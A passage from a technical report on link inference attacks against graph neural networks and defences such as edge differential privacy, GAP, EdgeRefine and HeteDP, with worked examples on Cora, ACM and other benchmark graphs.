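PPGSL replaces the zeros and ones of the adjacency matrix with adjustable numbers, then alternates between two steps. In the first, the graph's owner trains a GNN to recognise the visible links in the current graph and uses it to guess the hidden ones, as an attacker could. In the second, the owner adjusts the graph to make those guesses worse while keeping it close to the original.

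PPNE chooses the best single change at each step. This can lead to a poor overall result, because two changes may work well together even if neither helps alone. PPGSL can adjust many links at once. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested it on six graphs, using node classification and link prediction to measure usefulness. They report a better balance of privacy and usefulness than earlier methods, and protection against several kinds of link inference attack.

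Anyone can compute embeddings from a published graph, but the data processing inequality guarantees that those embeddings contain no more information about the hidden links than the published graph and features do.

### Adding fake nodes or replacing the training graph

*How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* describes a defence called NARGIS that leaves the real links in place and adds fake nodes. The owner divides the graph into clusters and attaches a fake node to the most central node in each. Training then adjusts the GNN's weights, an imitation attacker and the fake nodes' features so that the predictions stay useful but mislead the attacker.

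In the paper's illustration, nodes a, b and c have posteriors of (0.3, 0.7), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6). Only a and c are linked, and they are the closest pair, at a distance of 0.14. The defence changes the posteriors to (0.13, 0.87), (0.35, 0.65) and (0.45, 0.55). The predicted classes stay the same, but b and c are now the closest pair, and an attacker with a threshold of 0.2 would wrongly link them. However, a and c are now the furthest apart, and the AUC has fallen from 1 to 0, so an attacker who reversed the score would find the link again.

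The owner releases only posteriors. The tests of NARGIS cover Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with all eight of He and colleagues' attacks and LinkTeller. NARGIS often balanced privacy and fidelity better than defences that add noise to the links, but it needed improvement against some attacks. Its limited reach may be a weakness. In a two-layer GCN, a fake node's features can reach only the central node and that node's direct neighbours, so the defence can affect nodes further away mainly by changing the trained weights.

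*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* proposes training on an artificial graph. The model's owner alternates between adjusting this graph and updating the model, aiming to keep the model accurate while hiding the real graph's structure. The paper tests the defence against its own attacks, which try to rebuild the whole graph from a model's outputs, and reports much less leakage with little loss of accuracy.

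How well either defence works depends on which graph the model uses to answer queries. If an owner trained a GNN on an artificial graph but ran it on the real one, the model would again mix the vectors of real neighbours. Its embeddings could reveal links it had never trained on, as the embeddings of an untrained GCN do.

### Stronger attacks and links that remain predictable

The defences protect different releases, and their designers tested them against different attacks.

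| Defence | What the owner releases | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selective noise | altered embeddings | a similarity classifier trained on a shadow graph |
| MC-GPB | a trained GNN and its outputs | dot products, a GraphMI-style attack and MC-GRA |
| PPNE | embeddings of an altered graph | mainly cosine similarity |
| PPGSL | an altered graph | several attacks on the published graph |
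| NARGIS | posteriors | He and colleagues' eight attacks and LinkTeller |
| Artificial training graph | answers to queries | attacks that rebuild the whole graph |

The evidence for all of these defences is mainly experimental and covers only the attacks tested so far. NARGIS and PPGSL train against an imitation attacker, which is more demanding than adding untested noise. But a real attacker can choose a method after the data is released, and can keep trying new ones because the owner usually cannot withdraw the release. A formal guarantee, such as edge differential privacy, limits what any attacker can learn about one link.

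None of these defences hides links that the node features already predict. On Citeseer, comparing features alone gives an AUC of 0.881. MC-GRA has an AUC of 0.871 against the GCN protected by MC-GPB, even with the embeddings, so this attacker would do better to compare features alone. On Cora, MC-GPB reduces MC-GRA's advantage over features alone from 0.083 to 0.035, and on Wisconsin it reduces it from 0.209 to 0.013. By this measure, MC-GPB removes much of the extra leakage to this attack, even though the attack's AUC on Cora remains above 0.8.

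Useful embeddings may also have to reveal something about links. Zhou and colleagues prove that if embeddings keep all the information that the links add about the labels, then

$$I(A; H \mid X) \ge I(A; Y \mid X)$$

I(A; H | X) is the information that the embeddings provide about the links to someone who already knows the features. It must be at least as large as what the labels provide. Under homophily or heterophily, knowing every node's class helps an attacker infer links, so embeddings that reveal the classes help too.

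Real GNNs classify imperfectly, so their embeddings can fall below this limit by losing some information about the labels. An owner can try, without harming classification, to remove whatever the embeddings reveal beyond the limit. Removing more means losing some of the information that makes the graph useful for classification.

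## Edge differential privacy

Edge differential privacy limits what a release can reveal about any single link, whichever attack the recipient uses. The owner provides it by adding calibrated random noise before or while the model uses the graph.

Take two graphs, A and A′, with the same nodes and exactly one link's difference between them. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-edge differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

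$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(A') \in S]$$

The inequality must also hold with A and A′ swapped. If A and A′ differ only in the friendship between Ana and Ben, no output can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the friendship as without it, or vice versa.

### What epsilon means

By Bayes' rule, the release can multiply an attacker's odds on a link by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1 this factor is 2.72, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, that the link exists. The table shows this limit for other values of ε and other starting odds. For a random pair of nodes in Cora, the starting odds of a link are about 1:693.

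| ε | Largest change in odds | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Random pair on Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 0.4% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 5 | × 148 | 99.3% | 94% | 18% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 81% |

At ε = 5, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain of a friendship they already suspect. An attacker who searches all of Cora without other evidence would still be wrong about at least four in five of the pairs they flag as linked.

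Wu, Long and colleagues prove a similar limit, that an attack's precision is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the density of the graph. If 1% of pairs of nodes are links, the limit keeps precision below 2% only if ε is no more than 0.69. They add that real attacks may fall well short of the limit, so a larger ε could give enough protection in practice.

### What the noise covers

Differential privacy survives post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by computing something else from a result that satisfies it, as long as they don't go back to the private data. If the owner adds noise to the graph once and then uses only the noisy graph, the trained weights, embeddings and posteriors all have the same ε. The owner can then send the embeddings to a search service and answer any number of queries without increasing ε.

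The rule applies only to later computations, so a formal guarantee for the posteriors alone would not cover the embeddings, which the model computes first.

An owner can also lose the protection by using the true graph again at prediction time. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *GAP* that an ordinary neural network can make predictions without its training data, but a GNN combines the vectors of neighbouring nodes for every prediction. Training the weights privately does not hide the links used in that step.

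In the chess example from the start of the report, Ben's value after one round on the true graph is about 0.41 if he is friends with Ana and 0 if he isn't. An output of 0 is certain without the friendship and impossible with it, so no finite ε satisfies the inequality, however much noise the owner added during training.

Wu, Long and colleagues avoid this by training and predicting on the same noisy graph. If the owner instead made a second noisy copy of the true graph for the predictions, the two values of ε would add, so two releases at ε = 1 would only guarantee ε = 2. This doesn't apply when the training and prediction graphs have no links in common, so an owner who trains on the Spanish Twitch graph and predicts on the Russian one can use the full ε for each.

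### Randomised response on Cora

The simplest way to provide the guarantee is randomised response. The owner goes through every pair of nodes and flips its entry in the adjacency matrix, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 1, this probability is 27%, so a linked pair appears linked 73% of the time and an unlinked pair appears linked 27% of the time. Before rounding, the ratio between these two probabilities is e. EdgeRand, which Wu, Long and colleagues tested, is a version of this method.

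Cora has 5,278 links and about 3.66 million unlinked pairs, so even a small flip probability creates many false links.

| ε | Flip probability | True links that survive | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3,860 | 984,000 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 5,240 | 24,500 |
| 8 | 0.034% | 5,276 | 1,230 |

At ε = 1, the average document has about 730 links instead of four, and almost all of them are false. A GCN that averages over so many random neighbours gives most documents similar embeddings. At ε = 8, the graph is close to the original, but the guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain about a suspected link.

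The extra links also take up memory. Wu, Long and colleagues could not run EdgeRand on Flickr at ε = 4 or below because the noisy graph did not fit on their 11-gigabyte graphics card.

They designed LapGraph, which keeps only the largest noisy entries, to avoid this problem. The noisy count that decides how many entries to keep uses a small part of ε. Suppose the count comes out right and its share of ε is negligible. LapGraph then keeps 5,278 links on Cora, and the expected numbers are:

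| ε | True links | False links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5,257 |
| 5 | 930 | 4,350 |
| 8 | 4,010 | 1,270 |

At ε = 1, about 0.4% of the links are real under both LapGraph and randomised response, which is the limit for a random pair in the earlier table. LapGraph makes the graph small enough to use but no more accurate. At ε = 8, LapGraph loses about a quarter of the true links, while randomised response keeps nearly all of them and adds a similar number of false ones.

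### Tests with LinkTeller

LinkTeller finds the links the model uses by changing one node's features and measuring which predictions change. If the model runs on a noisy graph, many of those links are absent from the original graph. Wu, Long and colleagues attacked GCNs protected by EdgeRand and LapGraph at ten values of ε, from 1 to 10, and gave the attacker the correct graph density.

At the smallest values of ε, the attack's F1-score fell almost to zero. At the largest, it came close to its score against an undefended model. The paper concludes that EdgeRand and LapGraph do not always stop the attack when ε is above 5. At large values of ε, models with EdgeRand were generally more accurate, while models with LapGraph resisted the attack better. This is consistent with the number of links that survived under each method on Cora.

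The noise protected users with few links better than users with many. On the Russian Twitch graph without noise, the attack had an F1-score of about 0.85 for users with at most five links and 0.76 for users with at least ten, so the noise must have caused the difference in protection. Randomised response gives everyone roughly the same number of false links, and it takes much less noise for these to outnumber three real links than three hundred. The model's accuracy did not fall faster for the less connected users.

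Wu, Long and colleagues compared the accuracy of the protected models with that of an ordinary GCN and of a network that uses only the features, which protects the links perfectly because it doesn't use them. In most of their tests, the ordinary GCN was only slightly more accurate than the features-only network, and nearly every protected model that stopped the attack lost a great deal of accuracy. On PPI, the features-only network was more accurate than the GCN, so an owner would gain nothing by using the graph.

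In a few cases, such as users with few links on the Russian Twitch graph, a protected model at ε = 7 was still more accurate than the features-only network, and the attack had relatively little success. But that experiment tested only one attack, and the guarantee at ε = 7 allows the odds that a link exists to rise by a factor of about 1,100.

### Adding noise to sums of neighbours

A GNN doesn't need to know whether each particular pair is linked. It needs the combined vectors of each node's neighbours, and one link changes such a sum only a little. Sajadmanesh and colleagues therefore add noise to the sums. Their model, GAP, works as follows:

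1. An encoder, trained on features and labels without the graph, turns each node's features into a shorter vector.
2. The owner scales every vector to length 1 and adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours.
3. The owner adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each sum.
4. The owner scales the noisy sums to length 1 and repeats steps 2 and 3 to reach nodes further away.
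5. A classifier learns from the noisy sums and the encoded features, and never uses the links again.

Because every vector has length 1, one link can change a sum by at most 1, and this determines how much noise the owner needs. With K rounds of summing, GAP guarantees

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

The guarantee is slightly weaker than the one defined above because it allows the probability of an output to exceed the limit by a small amount δ, which works roughly like the probability that the guarantee fails.

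The number of training steps does not appear in the formula because GAP computes the noisy sums once, stores them and reuses them for predictions. If the owner trained the encoder and classifier together, the sums would change at every step and need fresh noise hundreds of times. The final embeddings depend on the links only through the stored noisy sums, so the post-processing property extends the privacy guarantee to both the embeddings and the posteriors.

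If the owner wants ε = 1 with two rounds and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires a σ of about 7.6. For someone with four friends, the sum of the friends' vectors has a length of at most 4, so the noise obscures it. The length could be close to 500 for someone with 500 similar friends, and the noise would then have little effect. Sajadmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that GAP does worse on graphs with few links per node. Cora, which has about four, would be a difficult case.

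They also treat links as directed, so a friendship counts as two links, one in each direction. To protect both at once, the owner would need about 1.4 times as much noise.

On a graph from Reddit, GAP was more accurate than competing private methods when ε was 0.1 or higher. On three large graphs, it always did at least about as well as a network that used only node features. The design makes this likely, because the classifier can rely on the encoded features when the noise overwhelms the sums.

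LPGNet, by Kolluri and colleagues, applies a similar idea to counts. According to *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, it adds Laplace noise to each node's cluster degree vector, which counts the node's links to each cluster, and uses the noisy counts as input features. If Ana has three friends in a sport cluster, one in a music cluster and none in a third cluster, her counts are 3, 1 and 0. The noise might change them to 2.4, 1.9 and −0.6. The noisy counts still suggest that most of her friends like sport, but they don't identify those friends.

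### When users add the noise themselves

All the methods so far rely on an owner who holds the true graph. Under local differential privacy, each user adds noise to their own list of links before sending it to a server. *BLINK* (Zhu, Tan and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a contact-tracing app. The server may have users' ages and medical conditions, but each phone adds noise to the list of people its user has met.

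Local privacy usually needs more noise than central privacy. Zhu and colleagues report that earlier private GNNs were often less accurate than neural networks that don't use links. Their method, Blink, divides each user's ε between two reports. The user applies randomised response to their list of links and adds Laplace noise to their number of links.

The server uses the noisy contact counts to estimate how likely each pair is to be linked, since two people with many contacts are more likely to have met. It then updates this estimate with the noisy lists. Suppose the list's share of ε is 2, so an entry of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. An entry of 1 would then raise one pair's estimate from 5% to 28%, but another's from 0.1% to only 0.7%. With randomised response alone, the server would treat the two entries as equally good evidence of a link.

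Blink has three variants. One keeps only the links with a high enough probability, which works better when ε is small. Another uses all the probabilities as link weights, which works better when ε is larger. A hybrid combines the two and does well across the range of ε. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, all three produced more accurate GNNs than earlier methods.

The definition covers one entry in one user's list. But a friendship appears in both Ana's list and Ben's, so a server that receives both lists has two noisy reports of it. The two values of ε add up, so at ε = 1 per person, a server that starts at even odds could reach 88% certainty about the friendship, compared with 73% with only one report.

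*EdgeRefine* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) is a local privacy method that also starts from randomised response. The server then ranks pairs of nodes by Jaccard similarity, the share of their combined neighbours that they have in common, and uses the ranking to choose which links to keep. With *EdgeRefine* at ε = 2.5, a GCN on Cora was 19.7% more accurate than with the best earlier method, and a GAT on ACM, a graph of research papers, was 17.8% more accurate.

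The ranking has a hard job. At ε = 2.5, randomised response on Cora leaves about 4,900 true links among 278,000 false ones. EdgeRefine chooses most of its links with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 92% in this case. But that is the share of true links that survive the noise. Only 1.7% of the links in the noisy graph are true, so the accuracy of the final graph depends almost entirely on how well Jaccard similarity separates them from the rest.

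EdgeRefine also sets the size of the final graph from the original number of links. If the server learns that number exactly, the guarantee no longer strictly holds, because someone who knows every other link could work out the last one from the total. The practical risk is small on a large graph, and using a noisy count, as LapGraph does, would remove it.

Ding, Wang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the graph from EdgeRefine's output. The attack's relative absolute error averaged 1.962 on Cora and stayed above 1 at every ε they tested. A large average error is encouraging, but an attacker might still identify a few links with high confidence.

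*Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) lets each user choose a privacy level. The noise protects users' features and chosen levels, but the server holds the complete adjacency matrix, so this form of local privacy does not cover the links.

He, Tang and colleagues suggest that their framework could incorporate link protection. Letting each person choose their own ε would be awkward, because every link belongs to two people. If Ana chose ε = 1 and Ben chose the weaker protection of ε = 5, Ben's list of friends could reveal their friendship almost as clearly as if Ana had asked for no protection.

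### Auditing the guarantee

A mathematical proof applies to the method as written, but the owner's software may contain a mistake, such as using the true graph for predictions. An audit tests what the software releases.

In September 2026, Fatima and colleagues published an audit of two methods that generate private graphs. For each link they tested, they ran the method 10,000 times on the graph with the link and 10,000 times on the graph without it. An attack then tried to tell the two sets of releases apart. If it detects the link in a share TPR of the releases that had it, and wrongly detects it in a share FPR of the others, ε must be at least

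$$\log\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Under randomised response at ε = 1, an attacker who checks whether the link appears in the release has a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 27%, so the formula gives 1. Fatima and colleagues also allow for sampling error, which makes their figures slightly lower.

The tests covered 30 links in each of two networks. Karate Club records 78 friendships among the 34 members of a club, and EU-core has 745 email links among 101 people at a European institution. Besides randomised response, the tests included PrivGraph, which groups nodes into communities and rebuilds the graph from noisy counts of the links within and between them. The table gives the average lower bound on ε from checking the link itself.

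| Method and network | Claimed ε = 1 | Claimed ε = 5 | Claimed ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, Karate Club | 0.925 | 4.585 | 6.295 |
| Randomised response, EU-core | 0.914 | 4.586 | 6.295 |
| PrivGraph, Karate Club | 0.003 | 0.251 | 0.407 |
| PrivGraph, EU-core | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For randomised response, the audit finds nearly all the leakage that the guarantee allows at ε = 1 and ε = 5. The largest bounds on Karate Club, 1.014 and 5.024, slightly exceed the claimed values. Each bound has a small chance of being too high, and these are the highest of 30, so they are weak evidence of a fault.

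The figure of 6.295 reflects the size of the test. Fatima and colleagues kept 2,000 releases of each kind for the final measurement. Even if the attack raises no false alarms in 2,000 releases, its true false-alarm rate could be almost 0.2%, so the audit cannot confirm an ε much above 6.

PrivGraph's low figures are harder to interpret, because it may leak much less than its guarantee allows, or a better attack might find more. On Karate Club at ε = 5, Fatima and colleagues removed the tested link from every release and trained a GNN on what remained around it. This attack still gave a bound of 0.192, while an attack based on standard measures, such as the number of common neighbours, gave 0.071. PrivGraph therefore leaves traces of a link in its surroundings that can't be fully detected with simple statistics. On EU-core the attacks found nothing, but they covered only 30 of the 745 links.

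### Several links at once

The guarantee weakens when an attacker wants to learn about several links together. According to *Towards Private Learning on Decentralized Graphs with Local Differential Privacy* (2022), a method that protects one link can also protect a group of k links, a property called group privacy. The limit for the group is kε, so at ε = 1, ten links together have the same protection as one link at ε = 10.

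An attacker can exceed the confidence limit for a single link when links depend on each other. Suppose five people either all belong to a secret committee, in which case all ten pairs are linked, or have no links at all. The owner uses randomised response at ε = 1, and seven of the ten pairs appear linked. Each of these seven multiplies the odds that the committee exists by e, and each of the other three divides them by e. The total factor is $e^4$, or about 55. An attacker who started at even odds is therefore 98% sure that the committee exists and that every pair is linked, compared with the 73% limit for a single link.

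Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. An owner who publishes a new noisy version of the same graph every month at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 12 after a year. Fatima and colleagues audit a single release and leave repeated releases to future work.

An owner can instead aim for node differential privacy, which hides a person together with all their links. This requires far more noise. In GAP, the owner has to limit each person to D links, and the noise must cover a change of up to D links at once. The features and labels also need protection, so the owner must train the encoder and classifier privately.

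*Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* tested six methods with edge differential privacy, including EdgeRand, LapGraph, PrivGraph, GAP and LPGNet, against attacks that rebuild the whole graph. Each method either left much of the graph recoverable or made the model much less accurate. These results are consistent with the methods' guarantees, which limit the effect of any one link on what is released but allow the release to reveal a great deal about thousands of links.

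Finally, the guarantee does not cover what an attacker could infer without the link. It only limits how much the release depends on whether Ana and Ben's friendship is in the graph. If their profiles or mutual friends make the friendship likely, the attacker will suspect it either way. This is why the similarity attack that D'Angelo and colleagues tested could still find deleted links after retraining, even though retraining without a link corresponds to ε = 0 for that link, the strictest guarantee possible.

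Noise that hides each link can also leave the classes visible, because a class depends on the features and on many links at once.

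## Graphs with several types of nodes and links

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or link. For example, a hospital group's records might link patients to the clinics they attend and the drugs they take, and clinics to the drugs they dispense. A knowledge graph is a heterogeneous graph that stores facts as triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Ana, takes, insulin).

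Models for these graphs often predict classes for only one type of node. The other types may have embeddings but no posteriors, so a posterior-only defence has nothing to alter for them.

### Typed layers and metapaths

A GCN multiplies every neighbour's vector by the same weights. This doesn't work well if one neighbour is a clinic and another is a drug, because their features mean different things and may not even have the same length. A relational GCN (RGCN) has a separate weight matrix for each type of link:

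$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_u^{(l)} + \sum_r \frac{1}{|N_r(u)|}\sum_{v \in N_r(u)} W_r h_v^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $N_r(u)$ contains u's neighbours along links of type r. Ana's new vector combines her own vector, the average of her clinics' vectors and the average of her drugs' vectors, with different transformations for the clinics' and drugs' vectors. With two layers, information can pass from Ben to Ana through a clinic they both attend.

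Other models use metapaths, which are sequences of node types. The metapath patient–clinic–patient connects two patients of the same clinic. Suppose Ana attends the north clinic, Cal attends the south clinic and Ben attends both. If B has a row for each patient and a column for each clinic, multiplying B by its transpose counts the metapaths:

$$BB^{T} = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\1&2&1\\0&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

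In the first row, Ana shares one clinic with Ben and none with Cal. The diagonal counts each person's own clinics. The heterogeneous graph attention network (HAN) mixes patients' vectors along such metapaths and learns how much weight to give each neighbour and each metapath. The owner chooses the metapaths for HAN, while a model called GTN learns them.

Heterogeneity is different from heterophily, which means that linked nodes tend to differ in class. A graph containing only web pages can be strongly heterophilic but not heterogeneous. Some papers call a link "heterogeneous" if it joins nodes of different classes, even when the graph has only one type of node.

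*Heterogeneous Randomized Response for Differential Privacy in Graph Neural Networks* (Tran, Lai and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence called HeteroRR. Here "heterogeneous" describes the noise, which is lower for features that are less sensitive and more important to the model. The defence also randomises private links while using public links to preserve the graph's structure. In the paper's Flickr example, every node is an image. Links based on shared tags are public, and links based on friendships between the images' owners are private.

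### What changes for the attacker

The type of a link may be secret even when the link itself is known. For example, everyone might know that Ana goes to the north clinic every week, but not whether she is a patient or works there. An attacker then has to work out which type of link connects Ana to the clinic.

An attacker may also infer a hidden link from a chain of public ones. If a clinic dispenses only insulin and Ana gets a prescription there, she takes insulin, and deleting the link between Ana and the drug would not hide this.

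Types also narrow the search for links. The next table uses the version of the ACM paper graph from *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Recommendation* by Wei, Fu and colleagues (2022). This version has 4,025 papers, 17,351 authors and 72 fields of research.

| Pairs the attacker considers | Number of pairs | Links | Share that are links |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two nodes | 230 million | 17,432 | 1 in 13,200 |
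| a paper and an author | 69.8 million | 13,407 | 1 in 5,200 |
| a paper and a field | 289,800 | 4,025 | 1 in 72 |

An attack that finds 90% of links and wrongly flags 10% of unlinked pairs would have a precision of about 11% for links between papers and fields, compared with 1.3% in the earlier Cora example. A short list of possible diagnoses would help an attacker in the same way.

Comparing two nodes is harder, however, because a patient and a drug need not have similar vectors even if the patient takes the drug. An attacker may have to learn a score for each type of link. TransE, a common method for embedding knowledge graphs, gives each relation its own vector and measures

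$$\lVert h_{\text{head}} + h_{\text{relation}} - h_{\text{tail}} \rVert$$

A small value suggests that the triple is true. Suppose Ana's vector is (1, 0), insulin's is (0, 2), warfarin's is (2, 0) and the relation "takes" has the vector (−1, 2). Adding Ana's vector to the relation's gives (0, 2), which equals insulin's vector and is 2.83 away from warfarin's. Ranking the drugs by their cosine similarity to Ana's vector would wrongly put warfarin first, with a score of 1 against 0 for insulin.

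An attacker who has only the node vectors could estimate the relation vector from known links. If Ben's vector is (2, 1) and he is known to take a drug whose vector is (1, 3), the estimate is the difference, (−1, 2). In real data, the attacker would need more than one known link.

### Nodes with embeddings but no posteriors

Standard node classification tasks leave most nodes without posteriors because they classify only one type of node. Wei and colleagues classify only papers on ACM, and the usual tasks are to classify authors on DBLP and movies on IMDB. This version of DBLP also contains papers, conferences and terms, while IMDB links movies to actors and directors. The table uses the node counts from Wei and colleagues' paper on their method, HeteDP.

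| Graph | Classified type | Nodes of that type | All nodes | Share without a posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | papers | 4,025 | 21,448 | 81% |
| DBLP | authors | 4,025 | 26,096 | 85% |
| IMDB | movies | 4,278 | 11,616 | 63% |

Every link in these versions of ACM and IMDB has one end without a posterior. On DBLP, a link between a paper and a conference has no posterior at either end. An attacker who compares posteriors can't score any of these links directly. The attacker could compare the posteriors of two papers and guess that the papers share an author, but this wouldn't identify the author. An attacker with embeddings for both papers and authors could score each possible paper-author pair.

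Altering the posteriors would not change any of the node embeddings, for the same reason as in a graph with one node type. A defence like GRID would also need redesigning, because it compares a node's posterior with those of its neighbours, and a paper's neighbours in the ACM dataset have no posteriors. The owner could apply GRID to papers that share an author, but this would leave the authors' embeddings unprotected.

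This conclusion rests on how the models and tasks work. As with ordinary GNNs, no published experiment appears to have tested it directly.

Which node types have embeddings also depends on the model. An RGCN computes vectors for all types, but a metapath model can pass information directly between patients and compute no vectors for clinics. A link may also leak to someone who sees only predictions, even if one of its nodes has no posterior. If an attacker can change an author's features, a change in a paper's prediction may reveal that the two are connected. Altering the posteriors might weaken that attack.

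### Rebuilding a heterogeneous graph

Nearly all the direct evidence on link inference against heterogeneous GNNs comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Model Inversion Attacks on Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack, HeteGMI, searches for a graph that makes the target model classify nodes correctly. The attacker knows the node features, the labels and the density of the private graph, can run the model on guessed graphs, and sees its logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The attacker:

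1. starts with random link values between 0 and 1 for each type of link
2. combines them into one graph, runs the model on it and compares the predictions with the known labels
3. counts metapaths in the guessed graph and checks whether nodes connected by them have similar features
4. adjusts the link values to improve both results, while keeping the graph sparse, and repeats

Liu and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because the attacker does not see the model's weights. But the adjustment in step 4 uses the gradient of the error with respect to each link, and calculating that gradient exactly normally requires the weights. An attacker with only the logits would have to estimate it.

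Liu and colleagues trained HAN, GTN and RGCN on their own versions of ACM, DBLP and IMDB. They measured how well the attack distinguished pairs of nodes joined by chosen metapaths, such as two papers with a common author, from an equal number of unconnected pairs. The results therefore don't show how well it identifies a particular paper's authors. The table compares HeteGMI's AUC with that of cosine similarity between embeddings.

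| Model | ACM: embeddings | ACM: HeteGMI | DBLP: embeddings | DBLP: HeteGMI | IMDB: embeddings | IMDB: HeteGMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.553 | 0.758 | 0.544 | 0.848 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| GTN | 0.545 | 0.736 | 0.663 | 0.752 | 0.623 | 0.653 |
| RGCN | 0.546 | 0.736 | 0.545 | 0.868 | 0.618 | 0.674 |

HeteGMI does better in every case, but only slightly on IMDB. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is the only method that works on heterogeneous models. But GraphMI, the earlier attack for ordinary GNNs, has an AUC of 0.36 to 0.38 on IMDB, so an attacker who knew to reverse its scores would get 0.62 to 0.64.

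The low AUCs for embeddings are weak evidence that the embeddings are safe. The same baseline gave only 0.559 for a GCN on Cora, well below the 0.766 and 0.978 in the earlier tests. The baseline's average precision on the heterogeneous graphs also equals its AUC almost exactly in all nine cases. In a balanced test, this happens if a method only classifies pairs as connected or unconnected, without ranking them, and never classifies an unconnected pair as connected. If that is the explanation, an AUC of 0.553 means the baseline found about 11% of the connected pairs with no false alarms, and ranking all the pairs by similarity might have found many more.

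Liu and colleagues also added random noise to HAN's predictions on ACM. Even when the noise made the model almost unusable, HeteGMI, which relies on those predictions, still had some success. The test didn't include an attack on the embeddings.

### Noise for heterogeneous graphs

Wei and colleagues argue that defences for graphs with one node type can miss connections through other types. If the graph's owner hides friendships between shoppers, an attacker may still predict a purchase from the items and shops the shoppers have in common. They also describe an attacker who uses a similar public network to recognise a user and a business by the pattern of links around them, and infers that the user bought something there.

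The HeteDP defence adds noise in two stages. It first adds Gaussian noise to node vectors, in amounts that depend on the weight the model gives to neighbours and metapaths. It then trains a model to predict links, adding noise to the gradients. The owner divides ε between the two stages by adjusting one while holding the other fixed.

Wei and colleagues tested HeteDP on ACM, DBLP, IMDB and an Amazon graph of users, items, views and categories.

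| Graph | Link prediction AUC: no noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 | Classification F1: no noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 0.854 | 0.774 | 0.719 | 0.875 | 0.803 | 0.673 |
| DBLP | 0.797 | 0.739 | 0.628 | 0.873 | 0.398 | 0.301 |
| Amazon | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.602 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.953 |
| IMDB | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.531 | 0.485 | 0.401 |

The paper treats the lower link prediction AUC as evidence of protection, but it does not test a separate link inference attack. A recommender has to predict links between users and items, so a lower AUC also means worse recommendations. On DBLP, classification becomes much less accurate even at ε = 1.

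The stated values of ε are doubtful as well. HeteDP multiplies the noise on the node vectors by an extra factor, which Wei and colleagues set to 0.01, so the noise is a hundredth of what the usual Gaussian formula requires. The second stage adds noise only during training, so it does not hide the links used to make predictions.

In a later paper, *Heterogeneous graph neural network with semantic-aware differential privacy guarantees*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2023) propose HeteSDG, a defence that also adds noise to features and gradients. They test it against a membership inference attack that draws background knowledge from what the graph's different connections mean. The abstract reports that HeteSDG protects privacy on four benchmarks, but its resistance to membership inference does not by itself show that it hides links.

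### Hiding a patient's attributes but not their links

*Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Network Embedding for Clinical Events* (de Oliveira, Marcacini and Pimentel, 2021) describes PHINE, a method for sharing embeddings of medical records. Its graph, built from artificial patient records, has 1,834 nodes and 78,055 links, and connects patients to text about their diagnoses, symptoms and treatments. The attacker has the embeddings and some patients' private attributes, and trains a classifier to predict the other patients' attributes.

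PHINE trains embeddings to reveal useful medical information while hiding a private attribute. De Oliveira and colleagues compared its embeddings with unprotected ones in two tests.

| Information predicted | Purpose | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with PHINE | Guessing from class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prediabetes | useful | 87% | 77% | 61% |
| gender | private | 70% | 66% | 49% |
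| otitis media | useful | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| marital status | private | 74% | 60% | 33% |

PHINE protected marital status with little loss of prediction accuracy, but it reduced the accuracy of the prediabetes predictions more than the accuracy of the gender attack. Attackers could still predict the private attributes much more accurately than by guessing.

None of this protects the links. The training objective is

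$$L_{\text{links}} + L_{\text{useful}} - L_{\text{private}}$$

and the first term is low when the embeddings can reproduce the graph's links. The dot product of a patient's vector and a diagnosis's vector should therefore be high if the patient has that diagnosis, as in a graph autoencoder. An owner who used PHINE to hide patients' gender could make their diagnoses easier to infer.

### Membership attacks on knowledge graphs

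For a knowledge graph, membership inference can be the same as link inference. An attacker who finds out that (Ana, takes, insulin) was in the training data has learned that the private graph contains this link.

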